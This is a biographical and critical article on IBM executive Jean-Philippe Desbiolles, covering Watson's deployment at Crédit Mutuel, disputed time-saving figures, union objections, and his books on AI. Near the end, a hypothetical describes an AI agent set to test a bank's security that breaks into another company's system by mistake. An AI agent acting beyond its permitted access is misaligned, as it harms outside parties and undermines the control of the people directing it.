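# Jean-Philippe Desbiolles: career, books and public case for AI at IBM France

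## What path led Desbiolles from business school to IBM's AI business?

Jean-Philippe Desbiolles is a French business executive who made his career at IBM, where he sold artificial intelligence to banks and insurers and led projects for them in Singapore, New York and France. He wrote a book on AI in 2019 and co-wrote another in 2023. Several of his job titles contain "Watson" or "cognitive", terms that need some explanation to make sense of his career.

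### Watson and the "cognitive" system

IBM originally built Watson to answer questions. IBM's *En cas de victoire de Watson au jeu télévisé Jeopardy !* (2011), published two weeks before the machine's public test, explained that a team of IBM scientists had worked on it for four years and that the company had named it after its founder, Thomas J. Watson. The test was a match on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* from 14 to 16 February 2011, in which Watson beat two champions, Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings.

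The quiz is hard for a computer because the clues rely on puns, slang and words with several meanings, and because a contestant who answers wrongly loses money. Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence will not replace advice*, a trade-press report of Desbiolles's talk at a meeting held by Quebec's financial regulator, describes the method. The software analysed the wording of the clue, drew possible answers from a large store of text, ranked them by how likely they were to be right, and weighed the risk of answering against the possible gain. This took about three seconds, without an internet connection. The ranking was also a selling point. Desbiolles told the meeting that "Watson knows what he knows, but also what he does not know". The system attached a probability to each answer, and a low probability could serve as a warning to the user.

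IBM soon used the Watson name for much more than the quiz machine. *Bienvenue à l'ère cognitive*, a French slide presentation by IBM, describes Watson as an open cloud platform whose functions companies can build into their own products and operations. Its chart of functions includes keyword extraction, translation, language detection, emotion analysis and decision support, and part of the chart shows functions planned for the future. So a bank that signed up for Watson in the mid-2010s was buying a selection of software services, usually with IBM consultants to adapt them to the bank's documents and procedures.

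IBM marketed all this as "cognitive". When IBM (2015) launched a consulting practice called Cognitive Business Solutions, it described cognitive computing as a new model combining data analytics, the processing of ordinary language and machine learning (software that improves from examples). Bridget van Kralingen, then head of IBM's business services arm, said companies were collecting more data than ever, but older computer systems could not use 80 percent of what was available, such as images, voice and literature. IBM's pitch was that it would make this data usable and turn its clients into "cognitive banks", retailers and insurers. It had more than 2,000 consultants for the job and planned to train another 25,000 that autumn.

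IBM was arguing for products it sold, and parts of its case were weak. It gave no source for the 80 percent figure. Its main evidence was a survey by its own research institute, in which executives at the best-performing companies put a higher priority on cognitive tools than their peers did. The survey shows what executives wanted to buy, but not whether the tools worked.

Desbiolles (2019) made the same case for finance in the French journal *Annales des Mines*, repeating the four-fifths figure and defining AI as a shift from programming to learning, or from a deterministic world to a probabilistic one. A programmed system applies rules people wrote and always gives the same output for the same input, while a learning system picks up patterns from examples and returns the answer it scores as most probable. Desbiolles argued that banks and insurers should care because their staff work with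 expertise and documents, which earlier waves of automation had mostly not affected.

He had specific uses in mind. A customer adviser would receive a recommendation with the facts behind it, and could then judge whether to follow it. A bank's chief investment officer could feed all the bank's research into the system so that every adviser used it consistently. In risk and compliance, software could read a two-hundred-page file in minutes, where an employee needs hours, though he named no bank for this example and gave no error rate. Desbiolles expected these uses to end the hard selling that had made customers distrust their banks.

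Desbiolles said the bank's own staff also had to train these systems. "My banking clients are teaching Watson how to do the work of bankers," he said in Quebec. Insurance Portal reported that the system learned from what users taught it, from its earlier exchanges with them and from new information. Desbiolles compared it to a child whose behavior depends on its upbringing. In the same talk, he reassured advisers that they would keep their jobs, because risk is personal and the adviser and client would always make the decision.

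Parts of Desbiolles's explanation were imprecise. He said that Watson "is not programmed", which fits the training that bank staff gave it but not the four years of engineering behind it. He also used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of machine learning, saying that Kasparov's earlier wins had taught the machine to beat him. Deep Blue won mostly by searching through huge numbers of positions, and IBM's engineers and their chess advisers did most of the learning between the matches.

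Watson's record was mixed. In medicine, where IBM had made its largest promises, reports in 2018 revealed that some of the system's recommendations were dangerous for patients, and IBM later sold the assets of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *IBM vendu Watson Health pour 1 milliard de dollars* recounts. The failure in hospitals is weak evidence about the banking tools, because a mistake in helping a bank employee answer a customer does much less harm than a mistake in recommending a cancer treatment. IBM has since replaced the Watson brand with watsonx, which The AI Summit's *IBM's decade of AI* (2025) presents as the continuation of the same work.

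### Business school and consulting

Desbiolles came to AI from business rather than engineering. He holds a master's degree in marketing and finance from KEDGE, a French business school, according to KEDGE's *Jean philippe desbiolles*, an alumni portrait partly in his own words. KEDGE took its present name in 2013, when business schools in Marseille and Bordeaux merged. me.sh's *Jean-Philippe Desbiolles*, an undated online profile, gives his school's older name, the École de Management de Marseille.

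He spent four years there instead of three because he did his national service between the second and third years. He remembers the variety of the courses, which changed every semester, and credits them with the broad view that helped him start in consulting. He chose that field after his studies because he wanted a more technological path. He also says that case studies and projects with working professionals taught him to understand what a customer needs and translate it into a technology project, which is a fair description of his later job at IBM. He thinks the school's mix of cultures nudged him towards a career abroad without his noticing.

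He names neither his first employer nor the year. The author notes to his article in Annales des Mines (2019) credit him with twenty years at IBM, which would put his arrival around 1999. The report of the Quebec talk, written while he was at the Watson Group, puts his experience in financial services at more than 18 years. The two figures hint that he worked for banks or insurers shortly before he joined IBM, but they are weak evidence because both are round numbers from short biographies.

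### Singapore, New York and the return to France

The earliest record of a specific post comes from Singapore. Investment Asia's *Jean Philippe Desbiolles*, a contributor page on a finance site, lists him as Lead Partner, Business Analytics, in IBM Global Services. The page has no ordinary date, but it contains a ten-digit number that looks like a computer timestamp for 29 August 2012.

Later biographies give the Singapore job grander names. According to the author notes of 2019, Desbiolles spent three years as head of "Watson Singapore", with responsibility for South-East Asia. In the KEDGE portrait, online by April 2024, he headed the "Cognitive Business department" there. The dates make it doubtful that either name fits the whole period. According to the 2019 notes, he returned to France three years earlier, so around 2016, after more than two years in New York. He would therefore have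 left Singapore in late 2013 or early 2014 and arrived there around the end of 2010, before Watson played its match. IBM set up the Watson Group, the division that sold the technology, only in January 2014, and launched the Cognitive Business practice in October 2015. Most likely, Desbiolles ran a data analytics business in Singapore, Watson became part of the work towards the end, and later profiles renamed the job to match what IBM was selling when they were written.

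Singapore was still a good place for someone about to sell Watson to banks. DBS, a large Singapore bank, was one of the group's early customers. It bought Watson Engagement Advisor, a cloud service for customer service, marketing and sales, as part of a larger deal that included analytics software, according to WatersTechnology's *IBM Signs DBS to Fledgling Watson Group*. Piyush Gupta, the bank's chief executive, said customers now had far more information and choice, and that DBS wanted to use its data to offer them something more precise and personal. None of the profiles of Desbiolles connects him with that contract.

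In New York he was responsible for the Watson Group's banking business worldwide. His title in the report of the Quebec talk is "global partner"; in a consulting business, a partner is a senior executive who wins contracts and is responsible for the work. He said in the talk that banks were using Watson for customer service, investment management, and risk and compliance. Annales des Mines adds that he helped create the Watson Group but does not describe his role, and no other source confirms the claim.

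Desbiolles returned to France around 2016, within months of the launch of IBM's worldwide cognitive practice, and his new job looks like the French part of the same campaign. He was to create and run a team that would bring AI to companies in every industry. The 2019 notes give his title as vice-president of IBM Cognitive Solution France and name the main clients: Orange Bank and Crédit Mutuel in banking, Generali in insurance and Bouygues in telecoms. Zermatt Summit's *Jean-Philippe Desbiolles*, an undated speaker note, gives nearly the same title but places the post inside the Watson Group.

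According to the notes, he also built a team of more than 800 "cognitive experts" in France. That is surprisingly many, given that IBM had started the worldwide practice with some 2,000 consultants. The figure may include everyone who had taken a training course, or staff from neighbouring fields, since by 2019 he also ran teams for connected devices, blockchain and big data. Without a definition of "expert", it shows only that the French business was sizeable.

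The same notes are the earliest dated source for his nickname, the "French Doctor Watson", which they attribute to *Forbes* magazine. The nickname combines IBM's Watson product with Sherlock Holmes's companion. It does not refer to a doctorate, and no profile lists one. KEDGE, me.sh and the World AI Cannes conference speaker page *Jean-Philippe DESBIOLLES* repeat the nickname with the same attribution. None of them gives the title, date or author of a *Forbes* article, so the attribution can't be checked from these sources.

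That repetition is typical of the sources for his life. Nearly all are short texts that a school, a journal or a conference published to introduce him, and such texts are usually based on what the speaker or his employer sends in. The claim that he contributed to some of the largest cognitive projects in the world appears, with small changes, in the 2019 author notes, the KEDGE portrait and the Cannes page, none of which explains how size was measured. The four profiles agree, but they may well all draw on one source. They are reliable enough for the order of his jobs, which he had little reason to get wrong, but much less reliable on how important those jobs were.

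### The latest post on record

After building the French team, which sold Watson to many clients, Desbiolles became managing director of IBM's account with Crédit Mutuel, a French mutual bank that was already buying Watson from his team. At IBM, a managing director of this kind is responsible for all of the company's business with a single large customer. No source gives the year he took over.

His reported titles differ from this point. When he spoke at Cannes about generative AI in banking on 9 February 2024, he appeared as Managing Director and Vice President, Financial Services. The KEDGE portrait, online no more than two months later, describes him as "currently" in charge of the Crédit Mutuel account and also reports a "recent appointment" as vice-president for AI business development in EMEA, IBM's region for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In it, he refers to the EMEA post as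 his new role, so the appointment is hard to doubt.

Yet the latest dated source doesn't mention that position. Artefact's *Jean-Philippe Desbiolles*, the speaker page of a conference on AI in finance, lists him on 17 September 2024 as Managing Director, IBM Financial Services. He may have held both positions at once, he may have given the organisers the title that suited an audience of bankers, or they may have copied an old biography. The me.sh profile doesn't settle the question. It places him in financial services "today", but it calls the 2019 book his latest, so the text probably predates his second book, published in March 2023.

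The EMEA job is the latest appointment that any source reports, and the dated record of his posts ends in September 2024. It is unknown whether he still holds the job or still works for IBM. At that September conference, some eight years after his return to France, he shared the stage with Damien Ernst, deputy chief information officer of Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale, the largest group within Crédit Mutuel. Desbiolles had earlier brought Watson to the bank.

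## What did Watson do at Crédit Mutuel, and what was Desbiolles's part?

Crédit Mutuel had been an IBM customer for more than half a century when the two companies began to talk about Watson. The fullest account of what followed is Frantz Rublé's *La mise en place du cognitif au sein du Crédit Mutuel* (2018). Rublé, who wrote it as chairman of Euro-Information, the bank's technology subsidiary, was franker about the limits of the tools than IBM has been.

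### From proposal to pilot

In May 2015 IBM proposed to Crédit Mutuel that they work together on a French version of Watson. It showed the bank examples from around the world, and those from medicine, especially cancer care, persuaded the managers. In those examples, Watson listed treatments that might work, with a confidence score for each, and the doctor chose among them. The managers pictured a bank adviser in the doctor's place. Problems with Watson's medical recommendations later came to light, but the bank was copying the division of labour, not the medical software.

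The bank decided to go ahead at the end of June 2015, which by Rublé's account made it the first company in France to adopt Watson. That autumn it formed a team from its branches, computing staff and internal departments, joined by IBM employees from France, Ireland and the United States. The team chose to build an email analyser and two virtual assistants, and the bank gave its final agreement on 29 December 2015. Development took up 2016. According to Retail Banker International, 150 advisers in 20 branches tried the tools before the general release.

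### How the tools worked

Customers were sending the bank's advisers more than 300,000 emails a day. The analyser runs inside the advisers' email program. It compares each incoming message with a list of common requests, such as making an appointment, transferring money or blocking a bank card, to identify what the customer seems to want. It then marks the message as urgent if the request is inherently urgent, such as reporting a lost card, or if the customer's wording suggests urgency.

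Next to the message, the adviser sees a link to the program for that kind of request. If a customer asks for a transfer and gives the details, the link opens the transfer program with some of the fields filled in. The analyser can also suggest a reply from the bank's library of standard answers and add the customer's name. The adviser checks the result and decides whether to make the transfer. IBM added in an undated article from the Covid period that the analysis helped route messages to the right people, a function Rublé did not mention.

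The virtual assistants helped advisers find answers in a collection of 52,000 internal documents. The old search engine worked well only for someone who knew the right keywords. An adviser whose customer asked "can my son drive my car?" had to think of typing "occasional driver". The assistant accepted the question in ordinary words, prompted the adviser for any missing details and returned a single answer. The first assistant covered property insurance and the second covered savings. Customers had no direct access to either.

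All this took a lot of human preparation. Watson could already process French but had no banking data, so the bank's specialists labelled 10,000 anonymised emails by request and urgency. The team also built a dictionary of about a thousand concepts, described by some 4,000 language patterns. For the assistants, specialists sorted several thousand questions collected from advisers and matched them to passages in the documents. In 40 percent of cases they had to improve the documents first, often because a generalist could not understand them.

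Advisers could send in good or bad feedback, but specialists reviewed it before changing anything, so the system did not learn from its users by itself. Rublé called this a deliberate choice. Each of the 20,000 advisers had their own idea of what was urgent, and software that learned from all of them would never produce one consistent answer.

Rublé also reported the tools' shortcomings. The analyser missed irony, threats and anything a customer left unsaid. Two of the bank's specialists reading the same email under the same conditions as the software interpreted it differently one time in five, so software trained on their judgments could hardly do much better. The assistants gave a satisfactory answer in about two-thirds of cases, well above the old search engine. Advisers had to pursue the remaining questions elsewhere, for instance with the bank's support desk.

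### The union's objections

The union Force Ouvrière had attacked the project before the tools existed. In a March 2016 leaflet, *Watson ou l'intelligence artificielle au service du business !* (InFOs), it put the cost at more than €20 million for that year alone. It said that Michel Lucas, a long-time leader of the bank, expected to spend several hundred million over the following years, and that IBM's largest projects in France usually cost the client several million. The bank was also helping IBM to develop the French version of Watson, which IBM was already working to introduce at other French organisations, including the online bank Boursorama and the Paris public hospitals.

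The union's larger worry was jobs. It complained that the presentation to staff representatives had set no limit on what Watson might do, and it imagined a customer chatting with the software and opening a savings account without meeting an adviser. It cited a prediction by the American computer scientist Moshe Vardi that machines could put half of humanity out of work, but admitted that Vardi had not revealed his method. The union also implied that employees would be training their own replacement. Under the heading "Watson needs you!", its leaflet reprinted the bank's plan to collect questions from staff. Over three weeks, advisers in the participating branches would anonymously type in the questions they came across at work, in full sentences and everyday language.

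The bank's answer for years was that the tools assisted advisers. Its chairman, Nicolas Théry, called Watson "a perfect working partner to assist our professionals" in a statement quoted in Finextra's *Crédit Mutuel rolls out IBM Watson across branch network* (April 2017). Rublé wrote that the adviser alone made every decision, and advised against the term "artificial intelligence" because it caused needless anxiety. IBM made the same argument. Crowdfund Insider's *IBM Further Strengthens Partnership With Crédit Mutuel to Build Bank of Tomorrow* (2018), a report on the 2018 agreement, quoted David Kenny, then head of IBM's Watson and cloud business, on "empowering professionals with AI".

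The bank had a good answer to the union's imagined chat, since it did not give customers access to the first tools. Its answer on jobs was incomplete. Advisers can still make every decision while getting through more work, so the bank may need fewer of them.

### The roll-out and the Cognitive Factory

In April 2017 the bank announced that it was extending the tools to 20,000 employees in 5,000 branches. Rublé gives a lower figure for the first half of that year, 2,800 branches of Crédit Mutuel and CIC, a bank in the same group. The bank may have announced its planned total while Rublé reported the number reached so far, or they may have counted different parts of the group.

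According to IBM's October 2023 case study *Expert service, 60% faster*, staff asked whether AI would replace them, and the bank had to keep reminding advisers to use Watson instead of the older systems they knew. Advisers used Watson more as it improved.

A second agreement followed in May 2018. FinTech Futures' *Crédit Mutuel turns to IBM for major digital revamp* reported that the bank would use Watson in all its lines of business, including consumer credit, health insurance, payments, and risk and compliance. Crédit Mutuel also took IBM's cloud, with its Watson services in an encrypted environment in France and a backup in Germany. The deal included IBM software to detect cyberattacks and protect 10,000 advisers' phones.

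The two companies also inaugurated the Cognitive Factory, a permanent team inside Euro-Information that builds AI tools and spreads them through the bank. It brought AI engineers and banking specialists together with IBM staff, and its work included training and recruitment. According to Rublé, a team of that name already had about sixty members in 2017. It had 100 by the 2018 launch. ActuIA later counted 130 engineers, and IBM reported more than 150 people under Laurent Prud'hon in its Covid-period article.

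Prud'hon told IBM that the bank had chosen not to run small laboratory experiments: "We said it will work, it has to work". That exaggerates a little, given the pilot in 20 branches, but the bank did commit early. It signed before anyone had built a French tool for its advisers and set up a permanent team within about two years.

### How much time did the tools save?

IBM's best-known figure for the project is that advisers answer customers' questions 60 percent faster, but the claim has changed over time. In April 2017 Finextra reported that the assistants helped users find the right answers to most questions "more than 60% faster". A year later, Rublé wrote that advisers found the right answer faster than with the old search engine in 60 percent of cases. IBM's 2023 case study again says "60% faster", without the word "most".

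These are very different results. If Rublé is right, advisers saved time in six searches out of ten, perhaps only a few seconds each, and saved none or lost time in the other four. His version is easier to believe because it fits his report that the assistants gave a satisfactory answer about two-thirds of the time. But the stronger version appeared before his article, so IBM did not simply misread it. Neither company has explained how it measured the gain, and IBM's case study carries a notice that its examples illustrate results clients "may have achieved".

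Finextra reported that in an internal survey of the pilot group, 94 percent of respondents would recommend the virtual assistant to colleagues and 87 percent would recommend the email analyser. Rublé later put satisfaction above 80 percent. People who take part in a pilot are often keener than their colleagues, and neither source gives the number of respondents.

For email, IBM claimed that Watson saved more than two minutes per message and multiplied this by 7 million messages a month. That comes to about 233,000 hours a month, or 2.8 million a year. The total is right only if Watson saves the full two minutes on every email. But 7 million is roughly all of the bank's incoming email, at 350,000 messages a day over twenty working days, and must include thank-you notes and muddled complaints that the software can do little with. In its case study, IBM says Watson can help "deflect and address"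 only half of the daily emails. IBM also doesn't explain how it arrived at the two-minute figure.

The bank's later figures imply a much smaller saving than IBM's. Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale (2024) reported in a brochure that technology had freed 2.57 million hours of its advisers' administrative time in 2023, and attributed 35 percent of that to AI. This makes about 900,000 hours for all its AI tools, less than a third of what IBM's calculation gives for email alone. Even if all those hours came from email, the saving would be around 40 seconds a message at the email volume IBM gave. IBM's figure may cover more of Crédit Mutuel than this one group, since it refers to 30,000 advisers and the brochure to 25,000, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

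The 900,000 hours also fall short of the forecast made with the 2018 agreement. The bank expected to free 200,000 working days a year for training and sales, or 1.4 million hours at seven hours a day. The brochure does not explain how the bank calculated the 900,000 hours, so that figure is not a proper measurement either. It still suggests a real but modest benefit of about 36 hours a year for each adviser, or one working week.

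### What happened to staffing?

The available numbers show no collapse in employment. Alliance Fédérale had 77,280 employees at the end of 2023 and reported more than 6,500 permanent hires that year, although the hiring figure includes people who moved between companies in the group. It had 25,000 customer advisers, compared with the 20,000 that Rublé and the press cited in 2017 and 2018. It had also promised to invest the productivity gains from AI in jobs and development.

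None of this settles the union's question. Part of the growth came from reorganisation, as the group took in more regional federations over the period. No source gives a headcount for the same branches before and after Watson, and the bank might have hired even more people without the tools. Elsewhere in French banking, the link between AI and job cuts has become explicit. Writing for Force Ouvrière, Mireille Herriberry (2026) attacked a Société Générale plan to save €1.9 billion through AI and a smaller workforce, among other measures, in *La Banque fait des économies...les salariés en paient le prix !*.

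### What Desbiolles did

Desbiolles brought Watson to the bank only in a loose sense. When IBM made its proposal in May 2015, he was still running the Watson Group's banking business from New York. He may well have helped to win the contract, but no source places him in the negotiations. Rublé credited support from the top of both companies but named nobody at IBM. In 2018 Kenny, rather than Desbiolles, spoke for IBM.

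His documented part begins after his return to France, where he led first the team that served the bank and then the account. He also recorded a 21-minute conversation with Prud'hon, which IBM published to promote the Cognitive Factory. A June 2024 press release from Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale (2024) names him as IBM's managing director for the bank and quotes him on the three pillars of the partnership: technological innovation, faster transformation and the development of talent.

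The bank's specialists labelled the emails and rewrote the documents, Euro-Information and IBM engineers built the tools, and Prud'hon ran the factory. Desbiolles's role was commercial and managerial. He was responsible for keeping a large customer and selling it the next generation of IBM's products. Nothing suggests that he designed the analyser or the assistants.

### The partnership since Watson

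The partnership continued after IBM retired the Watson brand. Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale (2023) announced a "Quantum Factory" with IBM, organised like the Cognitive Factory, to find uses for quantum computers in banking. The June 2024 release set out 35 new uses of AI, built partly in-house and partly on watsonx, IBM's successor to Watson. This time the IBM software was to run on the bank's own computers. The first tools would include one for drafting replies to customers' emails, a task the analyser had handled with stored templates.

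That is the latest joint announcement on record. In February 2026, Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale reported in its *Résultats au 31 décembre 2025* (2026) that 35,000 employees used generative AI every day, for tasks such as writing up meetings and summarising documents, and stressed that it wanted to control its technology in-house. How much of this runs on watsonx is unknown. IBM no longer relies only on its own technology to sell AI to companies. In August 2026 it announced a strategic partnership with OpenAI, according to BFM Bourse's *IBM s'allie à OpenAI pour déployer l'IA dans les entreprises* (2026).

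## How did Desbiolles become a public advocate of AI, and what is the argument?

Desbiolles already spoke in public while he worked in New York, mainly to present IBM's product. In Quebec he explained what Watson could do for financial advisers. After he returned to France around 2016, he also spoke to people who were not looking to buy software, and his subject widened from Watson to people's place in a world with AI.

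### From client meetings to the stage

Desbiolles's move into public advocacy is easiest to see at the Zermatt Summit, a conference in the Swiss Alps whose organisers want to put people back at the centre of the economy. About 120 people attended in September 2017, including company heads, lawyers, philosophers and clergy. According to Zermatt Summit's *Humaniser l'innovation* (2017), the organisers' own account, Desbiolles gave a fifteen-minute talk on how AI would affect companies and joined a panel on how it would affect work.

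He told the audience that at IBM the French initials IA stood for "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports a person's judgment but leaves them the decision. On the panel he warned against making people believe that AI is superhumanly clever, when it is still a set of machines that men and women create, use and supervise. The organisers' summary of the panel ends by saying that AI, like every technology, will be what we want to make of it, which is close to the title of his later book. They do not attribute the phrase to anyone, so he may have introduced it in Zermatt or picked it up there.

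According to the author notes in Annales des Mines, Desbiolles also contributed to *France Intelligence artificielle*, a report for the French economy ministry, spoke at parliamentary forums and took part in television debates. He helped to bring the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition for AI projects, to Paris for its first European event, with nearly twenty start-ups. The notes don't include dates or programme titles for the debates, or describe his contribution to the report. The only press report of his speeches on record is Insurance Portal's account of the Quebec talk.

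His grandest public role is the hardest to verify. The same notes list him as rapporteur, the person who writes up a group's findings, for work on AI, jobs and skills at the Conseil de coopération économique (economic cooperation council), which they describe as a European Commission body. In his article for the same issue, Desbiolles calls himself a member of the council "for the European Union" and says it deals with AI and its effects on work and skills. A Commission body would have an official mandate, whereas a group that works on EU questions could be a private association. Neither text names the council's chair or any of its publications, and no other source on record describes it. The safest description is that he belonged to a group that discussed AI and work in Europe, without linking it to the Commission.

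His teaching is better documented. By 2019 he was lecturing and sitting on teaching committees at French institutions including Université Paris Dauphine and Mines de Paris, an engineering school. According to the World AI Cannes page, he also taught AI and data transformation to executives, including on the Executive MBA at HEC, a leading French business school. His 25-minute slot at that conference in February 2024 was about how to deploy "trusted enterprise solutions" in banking. Executives who attend such courses and talks are also the people who buy from IBM. That does not make the teaching improper, but it helps to explain why he talks much more about how to adopt AI than about whether to adopt it.

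### The 2019 article

Desbiolles's fullest statement in his own words is *Finance and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019), an article for Annales des Mines. He began by rejecting the usual name, "fourth industrial revolution", in favour of "human revolution", partly because the technology affected people's senses, by which he seems to mean that machines were learning to see, hear and speak. He also classed AI with steam, electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that spreads through the whole economy. He therefore warned bankers that their expertise would no longer protect them. The daily use of generative AI at Crédit Mutuel has borne out this warning.

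The next step in his argument was to define AI as a shift from programming to learning. He had changed his mind about what a machine can learn. In Quebec he had said that Watson could acquire knowledge and know-how, but not the ability to conduct oneself properly. By 2019 he said that people pass on that ability to the machine, along with emotion and personality. He expected customers to talk and even argue with software that would sense their wishes, joys and sorrows, though he admitted this was at an early stage. His example was a tool that detects the tone of a conversation, which is far from feeling emotion.

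Desbiolles counts empathy among six fields that AI is moving into, along with language, voice, vision, reasoning and knowledge management. A page later he lists it with teamwork, cooperation and critical thinking as an ability in which people far outdo machines. He wants European schools to give these abilities more weight, because schools now concentrate on knowledge and calculation, where machines have pulled ahead. Both statements about empathy could be true for a while, but children who start school under such a reform will not look for work for many years, and he offers no way to tell which abilities machines will still lack by then. The French version of his article includes a photograph of an IBM prototype debating a former Israeli champion in 2018, which suggests that the human lead in argument may not be secure.

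The article centres on what he called evidence-based systems, which show an adviser the facts behind a recommendation and leave the decision to the adviser. He expected advisers to use those facts to explain to customers why one product suits them better than another.

Showing the evidence helps, since an adviser who can open the source document may spot a mistake. But the adviser sees only the facts that the software has selected from documents that somebody at the bank has chosen. Judging those facts also takes knowledge of the products, which Desbiolles wants schools to stress less. Experiments can test whether people judge machine advice well, and the 2023 book contains one.

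In discussing the obstacles, Desbiolles writes that the systems make recommendations people would not have thought of, because people know too little and resist change. His remedy is change management, the methods companies use to get staff to accept new ways of working. This gives a reason to doubt his argument, which relies on people's critical judgment. An adviser who rejects the software's advice may be using that judgment or showing the resistance Desbiolles wants companies to overcome, and he does not explain how a manager could tell which.

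Desbiolles advised companies to move beyond isolated trials. He argued that a proof of concept, a small project to show that an idea works, neither brings AI to users sooner nor makes the next project cheaper. A cognitive factory like Crédit Mutuel's was supposed to do both. It would use common methods across departments, build components that the rest of a large group could reuse, keep improving every project, and handle training and recruitment. The savings are plausible, because much of the work in a Watson project went into preparing documents and examples, some of which a second project can reuse. But he gave no cost figures, and he didn't mention that a trial can let a bank find out cheaply that a tool isn't worth having.

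The article reflects IBM's interests throughout. Three of its five notes refer to IBM material. Desbiolles cited a survey by IBM's research institute in which 60 percent of decision-makers saw a lack of confidence and transparency as the main obstacle to AI. His solutions also came from IBM. He wrote that it was now possible to identify and correct AI biases in real time, and a note refers readers to IBM's announcement of AI OpenScale, a product for running and monitoring AI. He also wrote that NeuNetS, an IBM tool in which neural networks create other neural networks, would ease the shortage of data scientists.

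He offered no measurements for either product. The claim about bias is also too strong, because people disagree about what is unfair, and software cannot correct a bias that nobody has thought to look for. The byline does name the IBM Watson Group, so readers could see his affiliation.

Much of the article had already appeared in a marketing paper, IBM Institute for Business Value's *The client at the heart of transformation* (November 2017), which names Desbiolles as one of two experts. The paper describes the same shift from coding to learning, evidence-backed advice and cognitive factories. Its examples look unreliable. One "leading French bank" has 5,000 branches, 20,000 staff using the tool and 52,000 documents, while "another leading French financial institution" sorts up to 350,000 emails a day. Both descriptions fit Crédit Mutuel, so IBM seems to have counted one customer twice. The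 paper also says some systems review 800 million pages of text a second, whereas Desbiolles's article allowed several minutes for two hundred.

In the paper, IBM recommended giving the software a name and a personality so that users would form an emotional bond with it. This advice conflicts with Desbiolles's argument, because people who feel attached to an assistant are probably less inclined to question its answers.

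### The 2019 book

Six months after the article, Desbiolles (2019) turned its closing thought into a short book, *L'IA sera ce que tu en feras* ("AI will be what you make of it"). Dunod published the 145-page book in August 2019, with a preface by Damien Gromier and a subtitle announcing ten golden rules of artificial intelligence. The publisher's summary describes the rules as simple, pragmatic and drawn from concrete examples. Neither the summary nor the profiles of Desbiolles list the rules, so the summary is the best available guide to the book.

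The article opens with his irritation at hearing "everything and its opposite" about AI, including that it is all-powerful and that it is stupid. He complains that people theorise when they should act, and that they think about data but forget about learning. In his view, they also treat a human subject as a technical one, and credit AI with magic when its performance depends on how they use it. The article ends with a call to stop being "AI theologians" and become practitioners. He later gave fellow alumni the same advice in his KEDGE portrait, telling them to "be the doer".

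Desbiolles's central argument is that people create, train and supervise AI systems and ultimately benefit from them. What AI becomes therefore depends on people, and they should set the rules.

### Will AI be what people make of it?

The argument is a sound answer to fatalism, and Crédit Mutuel is good evidence for it. The bank chose, for instance, to keep customers away from the first assistants, and a different decision would have produced a different tool. But decisions shape any technology in this way, as the Zermatt organisers pointed out. Desbiolles needs a stronger claim, because he is telling individual readers that the result depends on them. The French title addresses one person with the familiar *tu*, while the summary and the article use *nous*, "we".

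That "we" includes people with very unequal power. At Crédit Mutuel, most advisers only used what IBM and the bank's specialists had built. In its leaflet against the project, the union Force Ouvrière attributes the decision to work with IBM to the bank's leaders (FO, 2016). No source on record mentions anyone asking the customers whose emails the software analysed. The union also wrote that Watson could act either as an adviser or as a decision-maker. If so, the employer chooses whether employees make the final decision.

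The benefits are just as uneven. When the software saves an hour of work, the employer gets that time first and can use it for training, more sales or a smaller payroll, although Desbiolles calls people the final beneficiaries.

Desbiolles could reply that this is why he wants more education and training, since an adviser who understands the tool can at least argue about how the bank uses it. That is a fair point, but he also wrote that nothing about AI is inevitable except that it will be everywhere. This exception is convenient for a company that sells AI, and it removes the most basic choice, whether to have the technology at all, which may be the one a worried employee or customer most wants to make.

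His stress on use suits IBM in another way. He presents it as a basic principle that AI gets better the more people use it. If a system disappoints, the obvious conclusion is that the customer has not used or trained it enough and should do more of both. The article describes nothing that would count as a failure of the product. Use alone did not improve the tools at Crédit Mutuel, where every change went through specialists. To his credit, Desbiolles warned that AI is "anything but magic" and that supervising its learning takes a lot of work.

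Nicolas Buttet, a Catholic priest on another panel at Zermatt, raised a different objection. According to Zermatt Summit, he argued that technology is not neutral, because it follows its own logic and so pushes users towards a certain attitude. For instance, an assistant that gives a single answer under a friendly name encourages users to agree. This influence is arguably still human, since designers chose the single answer and the name. If so, much of the responsibility lies with the company that designs the product, while Desbiolles mostly addresses the people who use it.

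AI agents, newer systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves, raise a problem that he did not have to consider in 2019. A bank might tell an agent to test the security of the bank's computers, and the agent might break into another company's system because it mistook that system for part of the test. No user would have chosen that outcome, so such a case would count against a simple reading of his argument.

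People built the agent, set the task and gave the program access to outside systems. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to blame the machine, but it shows only that people are responsible, not that they are in control, and Desbiolles conflates the two. His own comparison of Watson with a child allows for the difference, since parents have to answer for behavior they did not teach or foresee.

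## What does the Titanic experiment in the second book show about who should decide?

In his first book, Desbiolles argued that what AI becomes depends on people. His second, *Humain ou IA* (Desbiolles and Colombet, 2023), covers the narrower problem of how people decide when they have an algorithm's recommendation. Desbiolles and Colombet start by asking whether William T., a 39-year-old travelling alone in second class, survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The question leads into an experiment with 150 people and an AI.

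Dunod published the 160-page book in March 2023. Its full title means "Human or AI? Who will decide the future?", and in 2024 it won the general-readership category of the book prize awarded by InCyber, a French cybersecurity forum. The publisher sums up the experiment as showing that it is better to reconcile people and AI than to set them against each other. The summary has no figures for how much better the combination is, but another experiment from IBM gives an idea of the size.

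### The Titanic as a test of machine advice

*ObjectivAIze* (Baudel, Verbockhaven et al., 2021) also used *Titanic* passengers to study how people at IBM's client companies might work with algorithmic advice. Desbiolles is not one of its five authors, and no source identifies the study as the experiment in the book. The two may still be connected, since both come from IBM in France and address the same question. Thomas Baudel presented his team's results at a finance seminar nine days before the book came out. Without firmer evidence, it is safest to treat Baudel's study as closely similar and not to assume that his figures came from the book's 150 participants.

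The passenger list suits such a test because researchers know who survived and can mark every answer right or wrong. Baudel explains the task with a chart that groups the passengers by sex and class. Women in first and second class mostly survived, and men in second and third class mostly died. The chart is little help for men in first class. Subjects see one passenger's details and guess whether that person lived. Some guess alone, while others also see a suggestion from a recommender, an algorithm trained on the passenger data.

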